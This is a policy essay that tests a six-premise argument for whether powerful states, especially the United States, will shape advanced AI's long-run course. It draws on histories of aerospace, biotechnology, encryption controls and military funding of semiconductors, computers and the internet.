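# How governments shape general-purpose technologies, and what that implies for the long-run course of advanced AI

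## The argument that a powerful state will shape advanced AI

A common argument in AI policy is that a powerful state, above all the United States, could shape the course of advanced AI for decades or longer. Such a state has a bigger budget than any company and legal powers that no company has, such as the power to tax, regulate and bring antitrust cases. Governments usually get involved with a technology that changes society quickly or matters for national security, and advanced AI is likely to do both. If governments make lasting changes to what kind of AI people build, who controls it and what they use it for, choices that officials make over a few years could affect societies for a very long time.

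### The 80,000 Hours guide

The best-known form of the argument is in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Niel Bowerman, its specialist on AI policy careers, wrote the guide for Americans considering work in AI policy, and the organisation revised it in July 2023. The guide uses "advanced AI" to mean artificial general intelligence, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and also narrower systems that are still far more capable than those available when it was written.

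Bowerman starts from the claim that when a technology changes society rapidly, government is likely to get involved in developing it or governing its use. AI has applications in transport, health care, education and manufacturing. Its possible effects range from faster growth and cures for diseases to mass unemployment and, at worst, an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally final for humanity's prospects. As people see more of these uses and effects, governments will have more reason to act.

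National security is a separate reason to expect a powerful state to shape advanced AI, especially the United States. The US military has kept its lead over rivals for half a century in large part through better technology, and armed forces already have uses for AI in cybersecurity, logistics and image processing. Bowerman suspects that the national security agencies will want to be involved in the more powerful systems too.

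The US government also has the means to shape AI. The guide puts the federal budget at about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies, though that money has to pay for everything else the government does. Besides spending, the government can tax or give tax breaks, regulate, bring antitrust actions and require companies to put its contracts first. 80,000 Hours concludes that the US could end up influencing AI's long-term trajectory "simply because it is an involved powerful actor".

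For the original version, 80,000 Hours spoke with three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers to government, and researchers at AI companies and universities. Their informed opinions are useful, but they are not a study of what governments did to earlier technologies. People who have spent their careers in or near government also have some reason to think that government matters.

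Part of what Bowerman expected has since happened. In December 2026, private companies still build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, but governments have begun to intervene. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, the successor to the guide, lists a California law of September 2025 and a New York law of January 2026 that impose transparency rules on frontier developers. It also lists a presidential order of December 2025 meant to weaken such state laws.

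### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bowerman calls AI a general-purpose technology, a term from economics. Korzinov and Savin's *Pervasive Enough?* (2016) quotes a widely used definition from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. It describes "a single generic technology, recognizable as such over its whole lifetime", which at first has "much scope for improvement" and eventually "comes to be widely used", with "many uses" and "many spillover effects".

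Electricity is the standard example, and its use in factories shows what a spillover is. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, so those that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of production. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* traces the effects of that rearrangement through Ford's assembly line and the family car to the suburb.

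The boundaries of the concept are vague. Bekar and colleagues require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen, but they accept that membership is "a matter of degree". The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, wondered why the list included ships but not the screw.

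Researchers once disputed whether AI was a general-purpose technology. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, looked at research papers on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and found that it was growing rapidly, spreading into new fields and having an impact there. *Position* (2023), a critical paper on claims about language models, objected that few parts of the economy used such models and that it was too early to know their spillovers. AI has since spread enough that the objection about use no longer holds.

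This definition gives reasons both for and against expecting a state to shape such a technology. If a technology has much room for improvement, its eventual form is still open, and a government that acts early may be able to influence it. But a technology with many uses also has many users, and some of the uses are unexpected, which makes them hard for a government to direct. Inventors built the first computers for specific jobs, and few people foresaw how general they would become.

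### Speed, direction and the long run

A road can illustrate the other terms in the argument. *Development* is building an AI system, as a crew builds a road. *Deployment* is putting the system to use, as when the town opens the road to traffic. *Acceleration* is making a technology arrive or spread sooner without changing its form or use. The town does this if it pays for night shifts and gets the same road a year early. *Steering* is changing which version of a technology people build, who controls it or what they use it for. The town does this if it routes the road past the hospital or bans lorries from it. The *long-run trajectory* is the course of a technology, and of the society that uses it, over many decades or longer. For the road, this is the pattern of streets and houses that grows up along it and remains long after the town has resurfaced it.

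Economists use "steering" in a related sense. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study how far policy should direct innovation when new technology lowers the value of labour, and find that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. Writers on AI often use the word to make the point that regulation can do more than slow things down. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes governance as a way to shape the direction and quality of AI development as well as to slow it, with instruments such as licences for models above a computing-power threshold and compulsory tests before release.

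The difference between speed and direction matters most over long periods, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, has a simple way to show why. Let v(t) be the value of humanity's situation at time t, however one measures value. The total value of the future is then the area under that curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from now (t = 0) to the end of humanity's future (t = τ).

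Suppose a burst of progress puts everything one year ahead of schedule. If the end date τ stays the same, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level, so the total changes by about v(τ) − v(0), a gain if things have improved in the meantime. But if progress brings on the end, for example through a weapon that someone was always going to invent, the end also comes a year sooner and the total falls by about v(0). In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this second case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

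Steering can have a much larger effect if a society could settle into any of several lasting states. Early actions may change which state it ends up in, and that difference then affects every year that follows.

In practice, a government can do both with one policy. The burst of progress Ord describes moves everything forward together, but a government that subsidises AI leaves law, schooling and safety research roughly where they were. Ord treats such uneven progress as a separate kind of intervention because it can change the shape of the whole curve. So a subsidy that only accelerates AI, on the definition above, may still change society's course.

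### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument from a state's power to its influence on the long-run course of AI needs six premises:

1. Governments get involved in technologies like AI.
2. Their money makes a difference to such technologies.
3. Their legal powers make a difference too.
4. Governments change a technology's direction or use as well as its speed.
5. The change lasts.
6. Division at home and rivalry abroad do not cancel it.

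Money and legal powers can partly substitute for each other. A government with little to spend might still regulate, and one with weak regulators might still be a large customer, so the argument can hold even if premise 2 or premise 3 is somewhat weak. The other four premises have no substitute. For instance, if a government's influence fades after ten years, its peak strength makes no difference to the long run.

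Premises 1 to 3, which Bowerman supports with the reasons already given, are plausible, though AI has so far been an unusual case for premise 1. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that private companies have developed powerful AI with very little government oversight, unlike nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Bowerman's version of the premise allows for this, since a government can get involved late and can govern a technology it did not build. This version is also easy to satisfy, because a government has "got involved" whether it funds a laboratory, takes one over or only passes a reporting rule.

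Premise 4, that governments change a technology's direction, has less support. 80,000 Hours worries about a race to the bottom, in which developers neglect safety to get ahead, and says governments could either worsen such a race or prevent it. Preventing it would count as changing the technology's direction. The guide's closest historical example is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries cut their use of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Governments did change what industry uses in that case, but Bowerman cites it to show that countries can cooperate, and adds that replacing those gases was far cheaper than giving up fossil fuels would be.

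Bowerman acknowledges that premise 5 is uncertain. Political scientists speak of path dependence when early events, even small ones, shape later outcomes, and they call the moments when this happens critical junctures. According to the guide, a career in AI policy can have a large effect only if AI has such junctures, and it may not have any. A note to the guide gives the industrial revolution as a cautionary example, because the economic and military lead it gave some Western countries looked permanent for a couple of centuries but is now eroding.

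Government policy on AI has already proved much less durable than that. US Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, and it was no longer in force by July 2025. Governments could also lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this could happen as advanced chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models, and that nobody may recognise the point of no return when it comes. If that is right, the state's influence depends on when it acts, and a large budget becomes less useful each year it goes unspent.

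On premise 6, Bowerman mentions that the branches of government and public opinion keep each other's power in check, and spends several paragraphs on how rarely countries solve hard coordination problems. For example, about three decades of climate talks had not stopped global carbon emissions from rising. But Bowerman presents these in the guide as difficulties for a person choosing a career, and does not discuss whether Congress, the courts or a rival country might undo what a president does about AI.

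### A key actor

80,000 Hours claimed in 2019 that the US government was likely to be "a key actor", directly or indirectly. This is a modest claim, because a key actor does not necessarily decide the outcome alone. Several governments and companies can all be key actors at once, and the result may be one that none of them chose.

Bowerman's advice fits the modest reading. The guide says that in the immediate term, the leading AI companies probably matter more to AI development than the US government does, and it generally recommends a policy job at one of them over a similarly senior job in Washington.

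80,000 Hours' later wording is bolder. Its successor guide says that the US government "may be the single most important actor" in how AI develops. A newer career review, *AI policy in the US government*, calls the federal government probably the most consequential regulator of AI in the world and says that its decisions on frontier AI "will shape the technology's global trajectory". The reason it gives is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all come under US authority, as do key parts of the chip supply chain. This is a good reason to think that the US could do more than other regulators, but it does not show that regulators will matter more than the companies they regulate, or that Washington will use its authority.

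A career guide also needs less evidence than a forecast does. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who goes into AI policy to have little social impact, but recommends the path anyway because the few who succeed might do an enormous amount of good. That advice requires only a fair chance that the US government will matter a great deal. To forecast how AI will develop, we need to estimate how large that chance is, using the record of earlier technologies. That means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the government's action, since a government can be involved at every stage and still change little if companies would have built much the same thing without it.

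## Why governments get involved in general-purpose technologies

A government has two main reasons to get involved in a general-purpose technology. Companies tend to invest too little in one, because much of the benefit goes to other people. And a technology with many uses usually has military ones, so a government may fear falling behind its rivals or depending on them. These are reasons why a government should act, but to test premise 1 we also need to know what governments have done. The encryption controls of the 1990s show that it is much easier for a government to get involved than to achieve the result it wants.

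### Why companies invest too little

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the economic reason in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). They distinguished the developers of a general-purpose technology from the industries that use it, which must also innovate before they benefit much. A factory owner, for instance, gains little from a better electric motor until the machines are rearranged, and has little reason to rearrange them until good motors are on sale.

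This creates two externalities, meaning effects on others that a decision-maker has no reason to consider. First, the developer pays for the improvement, but its customers keep part of the gain. Second, each industry that adopts the technology makes further improvements more profitable for the developer, and those improvements help every other industry, so each industry would like the others to adopt first.

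Suppose an improvement costs 100 to develop and is worth 12 to each of twenty industries. The total gain is 240, so society comes out 140 ahead if somebody develops it. But if the developer can capture only a quarter of the gain, it would earn 60 and lose 40, so it doesn't go ahead. A public contribution of 40 would let it break even. Taxpayers would be 40 worse off and the industries 180 better off, for a net gain of 140.

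Now suppose the developer can capture 45% of the gain. It earns 108 and builds without help. It breaks even at about 42%, or 100 out of 240. Above that share, the case for a subsidy weakens, because the government would be paying the 40 for something the developer would build anyway.

The developer's decision also depends on how many industries it expects to follow. At 45% it earns 5.4 from each, so it needs nineteen of the twenty to cover its costs. If it expects two to hold back, it won't build, and the industries that were waiting for the improvement will have been right to wait. A government may not need to pay for development then. It could instead promise that public hospitals and schools will use the technology, which would give the developer some of the customers it needs.

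A developer that needs no subsidy may still build the less valuable version of a technology. Suppose a second version of the improvement also costs 100 but is worth 300 to society, and the developer can capture only 35% of that value. It would earn 105 from this version and 108 from the original, so it builds the original and society forgoes 60. A payment of slightly more than 3 for choosing the second version would make that version more profitable. Governments may therefore have reason to steer developers' choices even when a general subsidy is unjustified. But officials must be able to tell which version is better, which is often difficult.

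Frontier AI now looks more like the 45% case than the 25% case, because investors are willing to pay for it. That weakens the economic reason for governments to speed up its development. They still have the same reasons to steer that development and to fund work whose benefits are hard to sell, such as safety research that every developer can copy.

### What makes a technology strategic

The security reason needs a similar test, since politicians are inclined to call any important technology strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods and technologies need attention from a country's top leaders. They proposed a formula:

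strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the extent to which companies, or separate branches of the armed forces, would handle the asset badly if each looked after its own interests. Nationalisation is the extent to which the benefits or harms fall on one country more than on its rivals, and does not refer here to public ownership.

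The formula multiplies the three factors, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry units depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it needs no special attention. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to copy, but brewing is too small an industry to affect a country's power. Basic medical research is important and companies underfund it, which gives governments a good reason to pay for it, but it is not strategic because its results spread to every country.

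Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic:

- The *cumulative* logic applies when an early lead makes it hard for others to enter. Their example is aircraft engines, where Chinese defence firms still lagged in 2021 despite government support, because research is expensive and much of the skill comes from experience.
- The *infrastructure* logic applies when the benefits spread through a whole economy or military, well beyond whoever pays. Germany had better radar than Britain at first, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them and no fighters took off.
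- The *dependency* logic applies when an asset has few suppliers and few substitutes, so that a rival could cut off the supply. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates for explosives. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply.

The infrastructure logic is close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument, but adds the condition that much of the benefit stays within the country. Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI and consider the infrastructure logic the most central, because AI could change so many industries. They see the cumulative logic in online platforms, where more users bring more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. They see the dependency logic in chips and the machines that make them, and think it gets disproportionate attention.

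They also argue that private investors will find it hard to capture most of the gains from AI. This is probably true, but it does not mean that investors will build too little. In the worked example, a developer that captured less than half of the gain still went ahead.

The three logics can lead to opposite policies. US companies had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell this equipment to China exploits China's dependency, but it also gives sales to European and Japanese competitors, which could then spend more on research and erode the American lead.

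Ding and Dafoe's theory is advice to governments, but their case study shows that governments often act for other reasons. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Americans feared losing their technological lead to Japan, US agencies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard products that several countries could supply. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making the US less dependent on Japan.

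US defence officials overlooked their dependence on a clothing-fibre company called Avtex until it announced in November 1988 that it was closing. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in US missiles and rockets, and replacing the fibre would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. Government and aerospace officials had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

These mistakes make premise 1 more likely to hold for AI. A government that needed a sound economic case before acting might stay out of many technologies, but one that acts whenever a technology seems important to national security will almost certainly act on AI. The same mistakes also suggest that government involvement may be badly aimed. Ding and Dafoe warn that cost overruns, lobbying and backing the wrong companies could outweigh the benefits of correcting the market.

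### Leung's model

Knowing why a government acts is not enough to predict when it will act or what it will do. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looked for a pattern in how governments had handled *strategic general-purpose technologies*, those with large economic value and a substantial effect on national security.

The model has three actors: the state, firms and researchers. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from misuse and accidents. Firms want profit. Researchers, by which Leung means people at universities and nonprofits, want to pursue research. These goals stay the same throughout, but the strength of each actor's position changes with research money, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern.

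In the phase of *emergence and promise*, several scientific breakthroughs show that a new field is worth exploring. Nobody knows yet what it will be good for, so private investors mostly stay away. The state pays for the research, and universities and government laboratories carry it out.

*Commercialisation and proliferation* begins when the technology's economic value becomes clear enough to attract companies. Private money replaces public money, start-ups multiply and the market becomes global. The armed forces start to want the technology too. As other countries build their own industries, the leading country loses some of its advantage, and its officials begin to worry about who else is getting the technology.

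In the *consolidation and contestation* phase, a few large firms come to dominate the market and their conflicts with the state get worse. The phase typically begins with a sudden event, such as a well-publicised failure or misuse, that frightens the public and builds support for regulation.

As the technology matures, the state depends more on firms, because they now do the best work, and tries harder to stop them from selling that work to the state's rivals. In terms of the six premises, Leung expects a government's money to matter most at the beginning and its legal powers to matter more later.

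Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Of seven candidates, these three scored highest on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use. Nuclear technology was excluded because it had too few uses, and microprocessors because Leung rated their relevance to security as low.

This way of choosing cases limits how well they test premise 1. If we pick technologies partly because they matter to national security, we should expect the government to have taken an interest in them. A harder test would include general-purpose technologies with little military value. The rating for microprocessors also looks wrong now that chips are a main target of US export controls, and Ding and Dafoe count integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onwards.

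### Aerospace and biotechnology

The state was most powerful in aerospace, which in Leung's account mostly means space technology. The government created NASA in 1958, during the Cold War, and it took over about 8,000 staff and three major laboratories from its predecessor. The military paid for much of the early work and remained a major customer.

Private investors later put in far more money, but companies still depended on government. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, became the first outside investor in the rocket company SpaceX in 2004, and a NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station was critical to keeping the company stable. The one serious conflict Leung found was over commercial satellite exports in the 1990s, when the satellite makers Loral and Hughes quietly gave way to the government.

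In biotechnology, the government paid for the early research but largely left scientists alone. When people worried in the 1970s about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, the scientists wrote their own safety rules and the concern died down. Companies became the main funders around 1980, helped by a Supreme Court decision that led to a surge in biotechnology patents.

The US government controlled biotechnology only lightly for nearly half a century, even though the possible dangers had been public knowledge since the 1970s. This was partly because an international treaty against biological weapons had kept military interest low for decades. The government tightened control after somebody sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001. Congress restricted which foreign researchers could work with dangerous materials, and the government set up an advisory board for experiments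 that could help someone make a weapon.

### Why US controls on encryption failed

Cryptography is the clearest example of a government trying hard to control a general-purpose technology and failing. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, government agencies did almost all American encryption research, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

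In the 1970s, academic researchers ended the US National Security Agency's monopoly on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Two years later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a practical version, RSA.

The NSA first tried to stop knowledge of cryptography from spreading. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering conference that the papers on their programme could break federal law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA used a secrecy law to block two patent applications from researchers outside government, then withdrew both orders after a public outcry. It had more success when it politely asked academics to show it their papers before publication. Many agreed, and the NSA reportedly suggested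 changes to fewer than one in ten papers.

By the 1990s the government was concerned about encryption products. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but leave a copy of the keys with the government, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Companies did not have to use it, and most did not want to, because they doubted that foreign customers would buy a phone with a back door for American agencies. An official request for comments drew 320 replies, all but two of them negative. Researchers at AT&T also found a way to bypass the feature that gave police access. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to get the market started, but fewer than 8,000 others were sold.

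Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only a much weaker kind abroad. The controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners once other countries made it too. In the 1990s a software trade association counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Some American companies supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries.

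The controls also made Americans less secure. According to a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, many companies developed only one version of their products, the weak one that they could export. The government relaxed the rules in 1998, then relaxed them much further in January 2000.

Leung concludes that firms won, for reasons that are fairly clear from the history. The mathematics was public, copying software cost almost nothing, and foreign suppliers were ready to take the business. Within the government, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several members of Congress also opposed Clipper.

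However, the government kept some influence. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, held an open competition and chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard, which people around the world now use. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had also been secretly weakening commercial products and standards. Analysts partly blame the old export rules for the many incompatible encryption systems that remained in use years later.

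In AI, the closest parallel to encryption software is a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free for anyone to download. Both are easy to copy and hard to recall. Advanced chips are a poorer match because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

### Where the model fitted

Leung compared the three histories with seven predictions about how relations between the actors would change as a technology matured.

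| Prediction | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state relies more on commercial technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop firms spreading the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| The state becomes less important as a supporter of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms become more important as supporters of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
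| Firms face more public anger for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Leung judged that 16 of the 21 entries match the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Leung refined the model while studying the same three cases, so it should fit them fairly well. Leung also judged the matches alone, without a numerical measure that someone else could check.

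The four predictions about money and commercial technology, and about stopping firms from spreading it, held every time, while the predictions about public anger and researchers' ethics mostly failed. Leung's explanation is that the public can only pressure companies it notices. Apple and Google had customers to lose if they helped the NSA. Telephone companies and small suppliers attracted less attention and cooperated more readily.

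Two other differences between the technologies matter for AI. Aerospace and cryptography began as defence technologies, so the government cared about security from the start, whereas biotechnology began as a civilian technology and the government's security concerns came later. Aerospace companies also could not survive without government customers, which gave officials leverage they never had over cryptography or biotechnology companies.

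Leung classes AI as a civilian technology, although the Pentagon paid for much of the early research. Frontier AI companies also sell mostly to businesses and the public. In both respects AI resembles biotechnology more than aerospace, so we would expect the government to get involved late and to tighten the law after a shock. But AI has far more military uses than biotechnology had, and no treaty discourages most of them, so the government has reason to get involved sooner.

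### Leung's predictions for AI

In the abstract of *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, Leung used the model to predict that AI firms would face stricter laws and more pressure to serve national defence, that researchers would lose political influence, and that the government would use export controls more. More than seven years later, we can compare these predictions with events.

The prediction of tighter law was about half right. Leung had seen the first signs when Congress held its first hearing solely on AI in November 2016 and members introduced six AI bills in 2017 and 2018. The California and New York transparency laws also fit the prediction. But the federal rule on sharing safety tests is gone, and the president has tried to weaken the state laws. Leung's model treats government as a single actor that grows more willing to legislate, so it doesn't account for a White House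 that tries to stop other parts of government from legislating.

The prediction about defence was right, though this was not obvious in 2018. Google had a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it. About a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Later that year it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, citing those principles.

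Leung expected the industry to split between companies that refused to work with the government on ethical grounds and companies that had no such objections. Instead, nearly all the leading developers decided to sell to the government. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was already a supplier when it later got into a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits the company put on military use of its models.

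The prediction of more export controls was also right, although the controls took a different form from the one then under discussion. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling a long list of AI technologies, including neural networks, computer vision and speech recognition. The important controls turned out to be those on advanced chips. They began in October 2022, and successive administrations have both tightened and loosened them. A January 2025 rule would have extended controls to the weights of the most capable closed models, but it lasted only until May. This is roughly what we would expect from the encryption case, since a government can track shipments of chips more easily than copies of a file.

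Leung deserves only moderate credit for these successful predictions. They had no dates or probabilities, and a prediction that something will "increasingly" happen is hard to get wrong over seven years. Some of the trends had also begun before the predictions were made. Besides the Commerce Department's list, there was an August 2018 law that strengthened the government's powers to block foreign investment in technology companies. Someone who extended the trends of 2018 would have made the same prediction about export controls without studying satellites or encryption.

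The prediction about researchers is a better test, because it went against what many people believed. After Project Maven, employees seemed to have a veto over their companies' military work. Leung thought their power came from a shortage of talent and would shrink as universities trained more people, companies concentrated on products and the government became more willing to restrict research. Researchers had lost influence as biotechnology and cryptography matured, and in aerospace they had played only a minor role from the start.

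In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build weapons from its AI principles, and its employees could not get it restored. But employees can still have power when they agree and can leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. That dispute was over who ran the company, and the government was not involved.

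## What public money did for past technologies, and what it can buy now

Public money probably brought several twentieth-century technologies into use years early, though it rarely determined whether they would exist. It had the most effect when a technology was young and the government was its main customer. Frontier AI is past that stage, and companies now invest so much in it that the US government would be a smaller investor than they are even if it gave AI the share of its budget that it once gave to reaching the Moon.

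### Ruttan's case for military spending

The best-known historical argument for premise 2 is in economist Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), which argues that American military research and purchasing drove the early development of aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. Ruttan thought the commercial version of each would have arrived much later without that money.

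Ruttan gave more weight to purchasing than to research, because manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. Suppose a component costs $100 at first, and the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. If civilian customers will pay only $50, only the military buys the first batches. After four doublings, funded by military purchases, the cost is about $41 and civilians start buying. A private investor could also cover the early losses, but only if they were confident that civilian demand would develop and willing to wait for it.

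Semiconductors fit this pattern best. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development. The Corps also paid for a large transistor factory that year and subsidised others at General Electric, RCA and Sylvania. In 1960, defence still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. Military buyers wanted a second supplier for each part, so knowledge of how to make the parts spread to new firms.

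### Which objections succeed

The economist Jurgen Brauer objected in *Review article* (2007) that Ruttan had picked successful cases, had not worked out what would have happened without the military, and had played down civilian inventors.

The first objection succeeds, because we cannot work out how often public spending succeeds from six successes. Military money also paid for failures, such as the 1980s missile-defence programme known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, which produced no general-purpose technology. Brauer lists important technologies that Ruttan left out, including the shipping container and modern pharmaceuticals. In *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs makes the same point, that Ruttan seems to have chosen the cases because the government's part in them was already known.

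Electric power, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, is also evidence against a general rule, because it did not need the kind of spending that Ruttan describes. By his own account, private inventors and companies developed it without military help, starting with the laboratory Thomas Edison set up in 1876. He credits the electricity industry with close to half of US productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s.

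The other two objections work better for some technologies than for others.

**Aircraft.** The early work was largely civilian. The Wright brothers paid for their own work, and according to *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, on the blog Nintil, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began developing jet engines with private money. The US government's aviation research committee, NACA, had looked at jets in 1923 and dismissed them. But civilian demand stayed small for a long time. American factories made 14,020 aircraft in 1918 and 328 in 1920, 256 of them military. Ruttan credits orders from the Army and the Post Office with saving the industry from complete collapse.

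Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, shows how hard it is to estimate how long a technology would have been delayed without public money. In the late 1940s Boeing doubted that airline sales would cover the cost of developing it. An Air Force contract for a similar plane, a tanker to refuel bombers in flight, solved the problem. But jet travel began without Boeing, when a British airliner, the Comet, started scheduled flights in 1952 (Ruttan 2008, *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*). The Comet doesn't show how long jet airliners would have taken without public money either, because the British government had also paid for jet engine development.

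Brauer goes further and suggests that military money may have diverted aviation from a better path. German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, and they lost out to aeroplanes partly because they were easy to shoot down. The passenger figure shows that civilian aviation had customers before the First World War, but not that airships would have beaten jets.

**Computers.** Brauer points out that John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States and Konrad Zuse in Germany had working digital machines by 1941. The Army-funded ENIAC followed in 1946, so computers would have existed without the Army. But companies might not have sold them as early. Remington Rand bought two of the first American computer firms, then showed little interest in the commercial market. IBM entered that market because of the Korean War, with a machine it first called the Defense Calculator. Brauer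 also argues that military secrecy held computing back and that military buyers may have locked in inferior designs, but does not name a better design that lost.

On semiconductors, Brauer objects only that the technology had civilian origins and that the military was "merely the most important early adopter". This is the weakest of the objections, because Ruttan thinks the military made the difference by being the most important early customer.

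**The internet and space.** The Pentagon's DARPA, then called ARPA, built the network that became the internet. Ruttan guessed that without military support it might have come a decade later. Brauer replies that the National Science Foundation, a civilian government agency, could have paid for the same research. For space, Brauer's alternative is the Vanguard rocket, which came from weather research and reached orbit six weeks after the Army's missile-based rocket. But a Navy laboratory ran Vanguard, so both of his alternatives still involve government money. They weaken the claim that the money had to be military, but not the claim that it had to be public, which is all that Premise 2 requires.

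**Nuclear power.** Ruttan considered nuclear power the clearest case of a technology that would never have existed without the military. The wartime bomb project built three new cities, and the Navy's submarine programme led directly to the first American commercial reactor. Brauer doubts that nuclear power is a general-purpose technology, since it supplied only 20% of US electricity in 2004. That is a good objection to including it, and Leung left it out for a similar reason. But nuclear power still shows a limit of public money. The state could create the industry, but concerns about safety, health and the environment stopped its growth in the United States in the late 1970s.

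Brauer therefore refutes the strong claim that these technologies would not exist without military money, but not the weaker claim that public money made several of them arrive earlier. That claim is strongest for semiconductors, the internet and space, though nobody knows how many years earlier any of the technologies arrived.

We also don't know whether the money was well spent. Ruttan called the military programmes inordinately expensive and said that in most cases nobody had calculated whether they were worth the cost. Higgs considers whether they were worth it the essential question, and quotes Ruttan's doubt that there could ever be rigorous statistical evidence on it.

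### Studies that estimate cause and effect

Economists have since produced some of that evidence. Their main difficulty is that governments tend to fund promising people in promising places, who might have done well anyway. A good study needs a comparison that separates the effect of the money from the effect of the recipients' existing advantages.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the largest sudden increase in research spending in US history. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development and its predecessor signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

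Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each made up of one county and one field of technology. For each cluster, they measured the share of 1940s patents that came from the wartime contracts. Before 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in clusters that later received a lot of money and those that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

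Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, is an extreme example. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell afterwards, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level. Across the country, the later growth came mostly from organisations that had not held wartime contracts. Companies moved in or started up near the talent that had gathered during the war. The growth did not depend on later federal money, although that money helped.

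Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other places, since companies that moved to Middlesex could have gone elsewhere. Gross and Sampat also compared countries. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting after the war rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. The war damaged British and French industry, but that would explain the gap only if the damage was greater in those fields than in others. Officials may also have picked fields that were about to take off, though this is less likely because they chose mainly by military need. Patent counts also don't measure how much the inventions were worth.

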